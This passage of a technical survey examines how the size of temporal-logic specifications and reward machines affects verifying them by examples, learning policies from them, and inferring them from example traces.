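Strict F avoids this problem because each level of nesting has to use a later moment. On a trace of n + 1 labels in which every proposition is always true, a formula in the first group is true only if its temporal operators are nested at most n deep. Giving this trace as a positive example leaves only finitely many formulas with different meanings, and each incorrect one can be excluded with a further example.

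Infinite traces can help. The trace that alternates between {p} and {q} forever violates F(p ∧ q) but satisfies all the nested alternatives, so this one negative example excludes them. Some longer formulas need traces that continue after an infinite stretch, which no one could observe. ten Cate and colleagues therefore also consider schematic examples, which are patterns that stand for many finite traces at once. Two are enough for F(p ∧ q) among all LTL formulas over p and q, interpreted on finite traces:

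- positive: any labels, then one with both p and q, then any labels;
- negative: any number of labels, none of which has both p and q.

Every non-empty finite trace matches one of these patterns, so a person who approves both has checked every case, but only by reading a second specification written as patterns instead of a formula. The method helps only if the patterns are easier to understand than the formula. The number of patterns can also grow quickly. For formulas built from strict F, ∧, ∨, true and false, the construction gives a set of examples whose total size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

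A weaker requirement is that the examples be enough for one particular learner, a procedure that outputs a formula consistent with them. A "characteristic sample" makes the learner output the right formula and keep it when further correct examples arrive. Every formula of LTL over finite traces has such a sample if the learner goes through a fixed list of formulas and outputs the first that fits, because the sample only has to exclude earlier formulas with a different meaning. This method can need exponentially many examples. Ten Cate and colleagues cite an older result by Barzdin and Freivalds that a polynomial number can suffice, but that result does not limit the length of each example.

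The known upper bound on the total length of the examples comes from learning an automaton rather than a formula. For infinite traces, it is enough to consider those that consist of u followed by v repeated forever, which can be written as the finite word u$v. An LTL formula of length n has a Büchi automaton with 2^O(n) states, and the DFA that reads the words u$v can be exponentially larger again. A characteristic sample for a DFA has a size polynomial in its number of states, so the sample can be doubly exponential in n. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that some formulas of length linear in n need a DFA with at least 2^(2ⁿ) states.

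The repeat-of-last task shows the same growth on finite traces. A learner that builds the DFA one state at a time needs at least one trace leading to each state. A patient person might supply traces for all 511 states when n = 3, but there are far too many states when n = 4. A learner that works directly with formulas might need far fewer examples. Whether LTL has smaller characteristic samples that avoid the automaton is still open.

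## How specification size affects learning a policy

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, stores one number for each pair of state and action. This number estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. When a reward machine supplies the rewards, the simplest approach is to run Q-learning on the product of the environment and the machine, which requires one number for every combination of environment state, machine state and action. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this approach as their baseline.

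The learner stores as many numbers as the product's reward table has entries, regardless of the formula's length. For n = 3 on the 100-cell grid, it stores 102,400 numbers for repeat-of-last and 4,000 for repeat-of-first, although the two formulas are equally long.

These counts give the memory the method needs, but they overstate the experience a good learner needs, because a step to the left moves the agent to the same cell whatever state the machine is in. Even so, plain Q-learning on the product learns the effect of each step separately for every machine state.

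### Updating every machine state at once

Suppose the agent takes action a in environment state s while the machine is in state u. It reaches s′, the machine moves to u′, and the agent receives the reward r. Q-learning then moves the stored value q(s, u, a) part of the way towards

r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and γ is the discount factor. If the episode ends, the target is just r.

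A learner that knows the machine can use the label of each step to work out the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore perform one update for every machine state after each real step, and call the additional updates counterfactual experiences.

In the coffee task, let x, y and the office be three neighbouring cells in a row. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves a value halfway to its target. An agent without coffee wanders from y into the office, later from x to y, and then from y into the office again:

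| Real step, taken without coffee | Value of this step without coffee | Value of this step with coffee |
|---|---|---|
| y to office | 0 | 0.5 |
| x to y | 0 | 0.225 |
| y to office, second time | 0 | 0.75 |

The last column comes entirely from counterfactual updates. If the agent had been carrying coffee, the first step would have earned a reward of 1, so its value moves halfway from 0 to 1. The second step would have earned nothing but led to a cell with a value of 0.5, so its target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. When the agent first picks up coffee, it already has values that lead it from x to the office, whereas plain Q-learning would still have zeros for those moves.

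Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these counterfactual updates converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof for ordinary Q-learning carries over because each counterfactual step has the same probability as a real one.

For repeat-of-last with n = 3, each real step updates 256 values, and the reward is 1 in the 128 cases where the set of earlier labels contains the new one. The grid has only 400 pairs of a cell and a move. Since the moves are deterministic, trying each pair once gives an agent all the information it needs to fill in the 102,400 entries, although the values still take many updates to converge.

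A larger machine then requires more computation. For n = 4, each step requires 65,536 updates. Using neural networks instead of a table, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained on 32 stored experiences per machine state at every step and kept up to 50,000 for each state in memory. At those rates, a machine with 256 states would train on 8,192 experiences per step and store up to 12.8 million. They note that the updates can run in parallel.

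In the experiments, counterfactual updates beat learning on the product in every environment, including the office, a grid inspired by Minecraft, and a box of moving coloured balls. These results give little evidence about large machines, because the largest machine among the ball tasks has only 27 states. Its task is to touch three pairs of colours, each pair in a fixed order.

### How many steps a learner needs

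R-Max, an older algorithm, assumes that an action earns the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it m times in the same state. Applied to the product, it may need m trials for every combination of environment state, machine state and action. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, split this count in two with an algorithm called QR-Max. It learns what each action does in each environment state, and separately how the machine reacts to each environment state. They prove that the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of optimal then depends on

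S · A · m₁ + S · M · m₂

instead of S · M · A · m, where S, M and A are the numbers of environment states, machine states and actions. The machine is deterministic, so one observation of each reaction is enough and m₂ is 1. In their experiments m₁ is 39.

With these values, repeat-of-last on the 100-cell grid with n = 3 gives 15,600 + 25,600 = 41,200 for QR-Max, against 3,993,600 for R-Max on the product with m = 39. QR-Max needs the second term because it observes the machine's state but does not know its transitions. A learner that has the machine needs only the first term, which does not depend on the machine.

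Trapasso and colleagues tested both versions on variants of the office grid with random slips in the agent's movements. The table gives the average number of steps before the learned policy was statistically indistinguishable from an optimal one:

| Grid and task | QR-Max, machine given | QR-Max, machine not given | R-Max on the product | Q-learning with counterfactual updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
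| 10 × 10, fetch a letter and a coffee | 4,150 | 14,483 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| 12 × 9, with walls and costly ornaments | 3,125 | 24,222 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| 15 × 15 maze, two coffee machines | 5,630 | 20,150 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

Q-learning with counterfactual updates used the reward machine but still needed more steps than R-Max on the product in two of the three settings. In the maze, the nearer coffee machine gives a reward of 1 and the farther one gives 1,000. Q-learning kept choosing the nearer one for a long time, while R-Max kept trying actions whose outcomes it had not yet learned. How an algorithm explores can therefore matter more than whether it exploits the reward machine.

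Other work bounds the regret, which is the reward an optimal agent would have collected minus what the learner collected. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, study episodes of H steps with a known machine. For an environment with S states and A actions, the main term of their bound over T total steps is proportional to √(H·S·A·T), and the number of machine states, M, appears only inside a logarithm. An algorithm that treats the product of environment and machine as an arbitrary environment cannot guarantee better than √(H·M·S·A·T).

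On the 100-cell grid with H = 50, going from 256 to 65,536 machine states multiplies the second expression by 16 but increases the main term of Lin and Zhang's bound by about 12%, for T = 2 × 10¹² and a 5% chance of failure. The main term starts to dominate only at roughly that T, so the guarantee is of little use for shorter runs. It also does not cover computing time. In its basic form, the algorithm recalculates a value for every cell, machine state, move and time step before each episode, or 1.3 billion values for 65,536 machine states. Lin and Zhang's experiments used machines for fetching and delivering one item or visiting two places in turn, and varied the environment and the episode length but not the machine.

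*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) considers tasks that never end. Its bounds depend on the diameter of the product, which is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one product state to another by the fastest route. For deterministic machines, the paper's algorithm has a better guarantee than a standard algorithm run on the product, by a factor between √M and M^(3/2). For a machine with 256 states, that is a factor between 16 and 4,096.

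The larger gains occur when the machine can reach only a few states in each step. Bourel and colleagues give the example of M machine states in a ring, where the agent can move the machine one place in either direction, but only when the agent is in one of two environment states. The agent changes environment state with probability 0.1 per step. For M = 100, the diameter is about 501. Their algorithm's main term depends instead on the time needed to travel between machine states that are reachable in one step from the same place, which is at most about 21.

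They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below a constant times √(D·S·A·T), where D is the diameter. In the hard cases used in the proof, the diameter is at least six times the number of machine states. Regret therefore still grows with the number of machine states in these cases, because the agent needs a long time to get through the machine.

Large machines differ greatly in how many steps an agent needs to succeed. The flat machine for "a then b, 512 times" has 1,025 states in a chain, so every successful episode has at least 1,024 steps. The machine for repeat-of-last with n = 4 has 65,536 states, but an agent in a corner of the grid can succeed on its first move by walking into the wall, which repeats the current label. If it keeps doing so, it can earn a reward on every step.

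### Learning with a hierarchy of machines

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested whether an agent learns faster from a hierarchy of reward machines than from an equivalent flat machine. They wrote the hierarchies by hand and made each flat machine as small as possible. The environment was a 13 × 13 grid of four rooms, each with a lava cell that ends the episode in failure. The three tasks were to obtain a bucket of milk, a book and quill, and a cake, with hierarchies of height 2, 3 and 4 respectively.

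In the hierarchical method, each call to a machine is a subtask with its own policy. At the bottom level, a separate policy learns to reach each kind of label, and all these policies learn from the same stored experience. Above them, each machine has a policy that chooses which call to make next. The method also works on a flat machine, with only one level of choices above the bottom policies. A third learner used the flat machine with counterfactual updates.

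All three approaches learned the bucket of milk task at about the same rate. On the other two tasks, learning was faster with the hierarchy than with either method on the flat machine. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues attribute this to rarer rewards on the flat machine. With counterfactual updates, the agent is rewarded only for finishing the whole task, while in the hierarchy the policy for each called machine is rewarded when that machine finishes. The bottom policies were the same in both hierarchical versions, so they cannot explain the difference.

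The advantage was small where rewards were not rare, as on a 7 × 7 grid or in the box of moving balls, and where the agent could reach the goal whichever subtasks it chose. The flat machines were also far from exponentially larger; the one for the bucket of milk has only four states. The experiment therefore supports breaking a task into parts, but it does not show how much an exponentially smaller description would help a learner.

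Learning each part of a task separately can also produce a worse overall policy. If the task is to get coffee and take it to an office, a policy that learns only to get coffee goes to the nearer of two machines, even if using the other would make the whole trip shorter. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that their hierarchical method often learned fastest at first but settled on worse policies.

### Policies that take the specification as input

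The learners described so far start from scratch with each new specification. A neural network that takes the specification as an additional input can learn one policy for many tasks and then attempt new tasks without further training. The form of the specification matters directly here because the network has to process it.

*LTL2Action* (2021) gives the network the formula as input. After each step, a program rewrites the formula by progression, so that it covers only what remains to be done. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph, turns the formula's syntax tree into a vector for the policy. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true". In the LetterWorld test environment, versions with progression did better than a network that received the original formula at every step and had to track progress through the task, and better than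 a policy that received only the propositions to achieve next.

The network's input is initially as long as the formula, and no automaton has to be built. *PlatoLTL* (2026) points out that each rewritten formula nevertheless corresponds to an automaton state, so the network must distinguish as many situations as the automaton has states. Rewriting can also lengthen the formula. For repeat-of-last with n = 3, each new label adds an alternative of about 16 symbols ("the final label is this one"), so after seven labels the formula has grown from 27 symbols to about 140. For n = 7, it can grow from 59 symbols to nearly 5,000.

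Progression also limits which tasks the agent can learn. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) notes that the reward requires the formula to become "true", so the method covers only tasks that a finite beginning of the trace can establish. For example, F G y requires y to hold forever from some moment on. Rewriting this formula after any label gives F G y again, so the agent never receives the reward.

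Other networks take a DFA as input. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a graph neural network on the automaton's states and edges. It accepts a list of small DFAs that the agent must satisfy together, which avoids multiplying their state counts. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the learning problem over a set of DFAs of bounded size. If a DFA is in the set, so is the DFA that remains after any sequence of labels, so the policy can also train on partly finished tasks. In graph neural networks of this kind, each round of computation carries information one edge further, so a fixed number of rounds cannot cover an arbitrarily long chain of states.

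*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) builds a Büchi automaton from the formula and extracts sequences of labels that lead to success. The policy receives only one sequence at a time, so the network does not have to process the rest of the automaton, but a program still has to build the automaton first. Its agents satisfied formulas they had not trained on, including some over infinite traces, more often and more efficiently than agents trained with earlier methods.

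Listing labels can take a lot of space: with the eight propositions of the office, 64 labels satisfy "coffee and no decoration". *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) therefore uses sequences of propositional formulas such as c ∧ ¬d, which has four symbols. This also lets the network combine propositions in ways it did not see in training. The method outperformed earlier ones but, like them, needs a correct labelling function.

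For the errand of bringing ten items in any order, the inputs compare as follows:

| What the policy receives | Size for ten items |
|---|---|
| Formula | 29 symbols at the start, fewer after each delivery |
| Single DFA | 1,024 states |
| List of small DFAs | 10 DFAs with 2 states each |
| Path through an automaton | at most 10 subgoals, in one of 3,628,800 orders |

The path is the shortest input, but something has to choose a good order before the policy can follow it.

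Tests of generalisation to longer specifications use fairly small ones. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) evaluates agents on sequences of different lengths and with different numbers of propositions. One of its formulas is

¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f))))

with 14 symbols. Its smallest DFA has nine states, because up to three partial attempts can be under way at once. They form seven non-empty combinations, and success and failure add two more states.

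Another formula in the test set ends with F(¬(f ∨ g ∨ h) U a), apparently to make the agent avoid f, g and h on its way to a. The F cancels this requirement because the "until" holds at any moment when a is true, so the clause is equivalent to F a. A network that reads the formula has to learn to ignore seven of the clause's nine symbols, whereas a minimal automaton for the clause does not use f, g or h.

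### Rare rewards and long tasks

A short specification can describe a task that is very hard to learn because of the environment. For example, the formula F w, where w means that the agent has won a game of chess against a strong opponent, has two symbols and a reward machine with two states.

A task can be hard even in a tiny environment. Suppose a corridor has 20 cells, each with four possible moves. One move leads onwards, the other three lead back to the start, and the agent earns a reward only at the end. The formula is F g, and the reward table has 80 entries. An agent that moves at random succeeds in about one of every 4²⁰ attempts, or roughly one in a trillion. An agent that remembers what each move did and systematically tries the others needs at most 840 steps. Both agents have the same formula and table, so the difference comes only from how they explore.

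Long tasks are also harder to learn. The bound for QR-Max grows with the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. If the reward is hundreds of steps away, an agent may need to raise the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99, which multiplies the bound by more than 100 even if the machine stays the same.

Exploration also seems to be the main obstacle for LTL2Action in some settings. *PlatoLTL* reports that LTL2Action made no visible progress in FrankaCubesEnv, even with a technique that had eased its exploration problems in another environment.

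Two experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues with HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that runs along a straight line, show when counterfactual updates help with rare rewards. In the first, the robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. An agent that learned on the product did no better than random after 30 million steps, while one with counterfactual updates ran nine laps per episode. Reaching either point is a success in one of the machine's states, so counterfactual updates let the agent learn from it even when it was supposed to be heading for the other point.

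In the second experiment, the robot had to reach a distant point F, and the machine moved through a chain of six states as the robot passed B, C, D, E and F. Counterfactual updates helped only in some runs, because the reward comes only at F and an agent that never gets there earns nothing in any of the machine's states. The hierarchical method did best, reaching F in fewer than 90 steps, because it also rewarded its policies for reaching each point on the way.

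On a straight line, the robot cannot reach F without passing the other points, so a machine with only two states, "not yet at F" and "at F", would define the same task. The four additional states made the specification longer, and the hierarchical method learned from them.

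## Inferring a specification from example traces

A person can often tell which runs of a robot succeeded without being able to state the rule for success. A learner then has to infer the specification from positive traces, which complete the task, and negative traces, which do not. For most formulas, every finite set of examples also fits some formula with a different meaning, so the learner usually can't guarantee that its result is correct. It can aim for a specification that is probably right about most new traces. The number of examples this takes depends on how many specifications the learner chooses from.

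### How many examples are enough

Let H be a finite set of candidate specifications that includes the correct one. Someone draws traces independently at random and gives the correct verdict on each. A consistent learner returns any candidate that agrees with all the verdicts.

Suppose the result should be wrong about at most a fraction ε of traces drawn in the same way. A candidate with a larger error agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm). To keep this probability at or below δ, it is enough to have

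m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, prove the case of a single candidate fixed before the test, where ln|H| is 0. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that case takes 30 examples. A larger H adds ln|H|/ε to this number.

For the repeat-of-last task with n = 3, the LTLf formula has 27 symbols. The three propositions, true, "last", ¬, ∧, ∨, ↔, X, U, F and G make an alphabet of 13 symbols, so there are 13²⁷ strings of that length. The smallest DFA has 511 states and reads 8 labels. Each of its 4,088 transitions can lead to any of the 511 states, and each state either accepts or rejects. The table compares the resulting bounds, and adds those for repeat-of-first:

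| Task, n = 3 | Candidates | Number of candidates, at most | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat-of-last | LTLf formulas of 27 symbols | 13²⁷ | 720 |
| Repeat-of-last | DFAs with 511 states | 511^4,088 × 2^511 | 258,500 |
| Repeat-of-first | pure-past formulas of 27 symbols | 13²⁷ | 720 |
| Repeat-of-first | DFAs with 10 states | 10^80 × 2^10 | 1,940 |
| Repeat-of-first | LTLf formulas of 135 symbols | 13^135 | 3,490 |

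For repeat-of-first, the DFA needs fewer examples than the LTLf formula, which has 135 symbols because it lists all eight labels.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. The count for formulas includes strings that are not formulas, and it counts formulas with the same meaning separately. The count for DFAs treats two automata as different even if only their state names differ, and correcting this lowers the bound to about 232,000. Loose counting does not fully explain the gap, however. *Automata Cascades* cites a 1997 result by Ishigami and Tani that learning an arbitrary n-state automaton over k letters takes a number of examples proportional to k·n·log n. This is both an upper and a lower bound, but it concerns the hardest automata of each size, and repeat-of-last may not be among them.

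The bound is the same whether the learner outputs a formula or a DFA. A learner that translated every 27-symbol formula into a DFA and chose among those DFAs would also need only about 720 examples. It needs so few because it excludes almost all 511-state DFAs in advance, which is justified only if the target has a short formula. Most 511-state DFAs have no short formula. If the target is one of them, the learner would find no consistent candidate or, with too few examples, a wrong one.

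Restricting the structure of an automaton has a similar effect. *Automata Cascades* proves that the number of examples needed to learn a cascade grows, up to logarithmic factors, with the number of components times the complexity of the most complex one. The number of states can therefore be exponential in the number of examples. For repeat-of-last with n = 3, eight flip-flops can record which labels have occurred. There are 3^64 possible update rules if each label may set, clear or ignore each flip-flop, and 2^2,048 possible verdict rules if the verdict may be any yes/no function of the new label and the eight stored bits. The product of these two numbers gives a bound of about 14,900 examples.

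### What the guarantee leaves out

The fraction ε is measured over the distribution from which the traces are drawn. If each trace consists of 20 labels chosen at random from eight, the final label has occurred before in 92% of traces. As a specification for this property, the formula "true", which accepts every trace, is wrong on only 8% of them and so meets ε = 0.1.

Roy and Huang ran into this problem in gridworlds, where the learner stopped early in 135 runs with a formula that was not equivalent to the target. Testing on 60 random runs of the environment exposed the error in only 3 of these formulas, and testing on 300 exposed it in 21. The remaining formulas disagreed with their targets on at most 0.2% of random runs.

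The bound also assumes that every verdict is correct and that H contains the right specification. Without these assumptions, the usual bound, which *Automata Cascades* uses, grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) handles mistaken verdicts by looking for the smallest formula that misclassifies less than a chosen fraction of the examples.

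### Finding the smallest consistent automaton

The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but not a way to find a candidate that fits them. For automata, the usual reference on this problem is Gold (1978), which people cite for the result that finding the smallest DFA consistent with the examples is NP-hard, so no algorithm always solves it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, point out that Gold's proof concerned Mealy machines, which produce an output on each transition, as reward machines do. They found flaws in later adaptations of the proof to DFAs and supplied a correct one for two-letter alphabets.

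A simpler proof by Zhang, for alphabets of any size, shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns the problem of colouring a graph so that neighbours have different colours into a set of examples. The alphabet has one letter for each vertex and one for each edge. The examples are as follows:

- the empty trace is positive;
- each vertex letter on its own is negative;
- for an edge between vertices i and j, with i < j, the letter for i followed by the edge letter is positive, and the letter for j followed by the edge letter is negative.

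The DFA must reach different states after two neighbouring vertices, because the same edge letter must produce different verdicts after the two. These states therefore act as colours, and a DFA with K + 1 states fits the examples exactly when the graph can be coloured with K colours. A triangle, for example, gives ten examples and requires four states.

Accepting a DFA somewhat larger than the smallest doesn't help much. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that, if the smallest consistent DFA has m states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding one with at most m^c states, for any constant c, unless P = NP. *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (2009) adds that hardness results based on cryptography apply even when the learner may output something other than a DFA.

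An agent that receives a reward at every step gets more information than one verdict per trace, but finding the smallest machine consistent with the examples is still hard. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) proves that this problem is NP-complete even if the examples are all the prefixes of a single string over two letters. The same holds for Mealy machines, so the result covers a reward machine observed along one run. With several runs, even approximating the smallest size within any polynomial ratio is hard. It is still open whether approximation is also hard with one run.

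All these results concern the worst sets of examples. If the examples include a characteristic sample for the DFA, polynomial-time algorithms find the smallest DFA.

### Finding the shortest formula

Short formulas are hard to find too. Fijalkow and Lagarde proved in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021) that the problem is NP-complete for three restricted versions of LTL. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) extended the NP-hardness result to full LTL and to CTL, a logic for branching futures.

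*Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) classifies the complexity of learning formulas for every combination of F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, without "until" or negation, on traces where exactly one proposition holds at each moment. For a fixed alphabet, the problem is NP-complete if the permitted operators include one of the pairs X and ∧, X and ∨, F and ∧, or G and ∨, and takes polynomial time otherwise. The formula for the errand task, F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, uses F and ∧, so it belongs to an NP-complete class.

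When the alphabet can grow with the examples, finding a smallest formula that uses only F and ∨ is hard as well. For example, to separate the positive traces a₁a₂bb, ba₂a₃b and bba₃a₄ from the negative trace bbbb, a formula F(… ∨ …) has to name at least one letter other than b from each positive trace. No such letter occurs in all three, but each contains a₂ or a₃, so F(a₂ ∨ a₃) works. With more traces, finding the fewest letters is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

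Formulas have some advantage when an approximate answer is enough. For formulas that use only X and ∧, Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm whose result is at most three times as long as the shortest formula. They also describe a simple search through all formulas in order of size. Its running time grows linearly with the number and length of the traces, but exponentially with the length of the formula. Even with a two-letter alphabet, each additional symbol in the formula multiplies their bound on the running time by 28.

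### Constraint solvers

A solver for propositional logic, called a SAT solver, can search for the formula. Roy and Huang describe an encoding in which numbered nodes make up the syntax tree of a formula of size m. Some variables determine which operator or proposition each node carries and which nodes are its children. Others represent whether the sub-formula at a node holds at a given moment of a given trace. Constraints connect these variables according to the meaning of the operators and require the root to have the right value at the start of each trace. The program tries m = 1, then m = 2, and so on, so the first solution is a smallest formula.

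The encoding grows with the number and length of the example traces. It has a truth-value variable for each node at each label of each trace, plus one for each node at the end of each trace. With 27 nodes and 720 traces of ten labels, that makes about 214,000 variables for the truth values alone.

*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) lists several tools of this kind. Flie finds the smallest LTL formula that separates infinite, repeating traces. LTLSketcher fills the gaps in a partial formula. ATLAS accepts general constraints on the formula's structure. Partial formulas and structural constraints both make H smaller, so if they are correct, they reduce the evidence needed as well as the time.

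### Enumeration and Bolt

Another approach builds formulas from smaller ones and checks them against the examples. For each formula, the program stores one bit for every moment of every trace, set to 1 if the formula holds there. On the trace {p₁}, {p₂, p₃}, {}, {p₂, p₃}, the bits for p₂ are 0101. Those for X p₂ are the same bits shifted left, 1010, and those for F p₂ are 1111. A computer can process many of these bits at once.

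If two formulas have the same bits on all the examples, the program keeps only one. On this trace, F p₂, F p₃ and "true" all have the bits 1111. Dropping two of them is safe, since a larger formula has the same bits whichever of the three it contains. With more or longer traces, fewer formulas have the same bits and each takes more memory.

Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, report that this search cannot go much beyond size 8. Their tool, Bolt, therefore stops there and combines the formulas it has found using only "and" and "or". For this step it needs just one bit per trace for each formula, showing whether the formula holds at the first moment, so many more formulas have identical bits. For each size, it keeps the 100 combinations that classify the most examples correctly. If it finds no solution, it splits the positive or negative traces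 into two groups, solves the problem for each group and joins the resulting formulas.

Bathie and colleagues compared Bolt with Scarlet, a leading tool that searches a restricted class of formulas and becomes unreliable above size 15. Each tool had 60 seconds per problem:

| Problems | Scarlet, solved | Bolt, solved |
|---|---|---|
| All 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |
| Events in a fixed order, 1,256 | 532 | 1,182 |
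| Events in any order, 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
| One positive trace, negatives that differ in a few bits, 500 | 3 | 304 |

Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the problems, and its formula was no longer than Scarlet's in 98% of cases. In the errand task, events can happen in any order, and Scarlet's restricted class of formulas fits that target well. An earlier enumeration program that runs on graphics processors could handle the traces of 11,038 problems, of which it solved 10,948 and Bolt solved 10,259.

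"Solved" here means that the tool returned a formula that fits the examples. Each problem had at most 100 positive and 100 negative traces. With 200 random examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound covers formulas of up to six symbols from an alphabet of 13, so a longer formula that fits the examples may be wrong about many new traces.

Bolt's speed would not help with repeat-of-last. The 27-symbol formula begins with an F that applies to the rest of the formula. Bolt stops applying F at size 8, so it cannot construct this formula, although it may find another that fits the examples.

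### Letting the learner choose the traces

Random examples are often uninformative, because almost all the remaining candidate formulas give the same verdict on them. Roy and Huang's learner keeps every formula up to a given size that fits the verdicts so far. It looks for a trace on which its current guess and another candidate differ, then asks a teacher for the verdict. Either answer eliminates at least one of them. If no trace distinguishes them, they are equivalent, and the learner drops the other candidate without asking.

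Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas of 2 to 7 symbols, counting a negated proposition as one. When the learner compared its guess with all rivals, it always found a formula equivalent to the target or, in gridworlds, one that agreed with the target on all possible runs. On unrestricted traces it needed 16.2 verdicts on average, including ten for the initial random traces. For targets of size 7 the average was 20.9, although the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas. For that many candidates, the bound for random examples is 184, which guarantees only an error of at most 10%.

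If every answer halved the number of candidates, 100 questions could single out one of 13²⁷ strings. The difficulty is generating and storing the candidates. In one run with formulas of up to nine symbols, the program generated 31.4 million candidates, about six times as many as with up to eight, and took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. If the number kept growing sixfold with each added symbol, a search up to 27 symbols would generate about 3 × 10²¹ candidates.

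A SAT solver used less memory, 0.6 GB at that limit, but was slower. For targets of size 7 with a limit of eight symbols, it took 22.4 seconds, compared with 8.8 seconds for enumeration. With a limit of nine, only two of eight runs finished within ten minutes. In all eight, the solver had already found a correct formula and spent the rest of the time excluding different encodings of equivalent formulas.

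The teacher in these experiments was a program that had access to the target and never made a mistake. The learner had the target's size to within one symbol. Roy and Huang also let the teacher give hints, such as "something required is missing", which the learner could use to search some formulas first. Correct hints reduced the number of verdicts by up to 16%. Wrong hints could keep the learner from ever considering the target, and they reduced the share of successful runs to between 54% and 74%.

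### Inferring reward machines

An agent can also infer a reward machine while it learns to act. In the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, the agent starts with a machine that neither accepts nor rejects any trace. Whenever the machine misclassifies an episode, the agent adds that episode's trace to its examples. A program that learns logical rules then looks for a machine that fits all the examples. It adds a state only if no machine of the current size fits, so the result has as few states as possible.

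The agent learns simple tasks first, and machines for harder tasks can call the ones it already has. The flat version of such a hierarchy can be exponentially larger, so this may reduce the search considerably. The experiments compared both forms on the task of obtaining a bucket of milk, which consists of making a bucket and one further step:

| Method | Form | Time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | hierarchy | 1.5 |
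| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | flat | 3.2 |
| JIRP | flat | 17.1 |
| DeepSynth | flat | 325.6 |
| LRM | flat | 347.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, which use the same method, and learning the hierarchy is only about twice as fast. The 1.5 seconds presumably exclude the time the agent spent earlier learning the bucket machine as a separate task. The flat machine is again too small to provide much evidence about exponential gaps. On three harder tasks, the method learned hierarchies in a few minutes at most, but no method learned a useful flat machine within two hours.

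DeepSynth and LRM were slow and returned large machines. DeepSynth's machines had 13.4 states and 93.2 edges on average, although four states and three edges are enough. Both methods search for a machine that predicts the next label well, whereas the other two methods search for the smallest machine that fits the verdicts. Any label can come next in this environment, so DeepSynth and LRM fitted accidental patterns in their examples.

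The way a method writes its edges also affected its performance. The box of coloured balls has six colours and 64 possible labels, and any given colour appears in half of them. Two edges with conditions are enough for "touch red, then green". JIRP, DeepSynth and LRM write a separate edge for each label, so they need 64 edges for the same task, and they performed poorly in this environment.

A library of learned machines can also slow the search, because each one adds a possible call to every edge. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues allowed only the calls the task required, learning in the Minecraft-like grid was five to seven times faster and needed 20% fewer runs of the rule-learning program.

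Before it can infer a machine, the agent has to succeed a few times by chance, and the learned subtasks helped most at this stage. In the four-room grid with lava, an agent that explored by single moves needed 128 times as many episodes to collect successful traces for the milk task as one that also used its policies for simpler tasks. The factor was 53 in a smaller grid with lava and 10 in the box of balls where some had to be avoided. Without such hazards, episodes were long enough for the agent to come across most labels by chance, so the subtasks made less difference.
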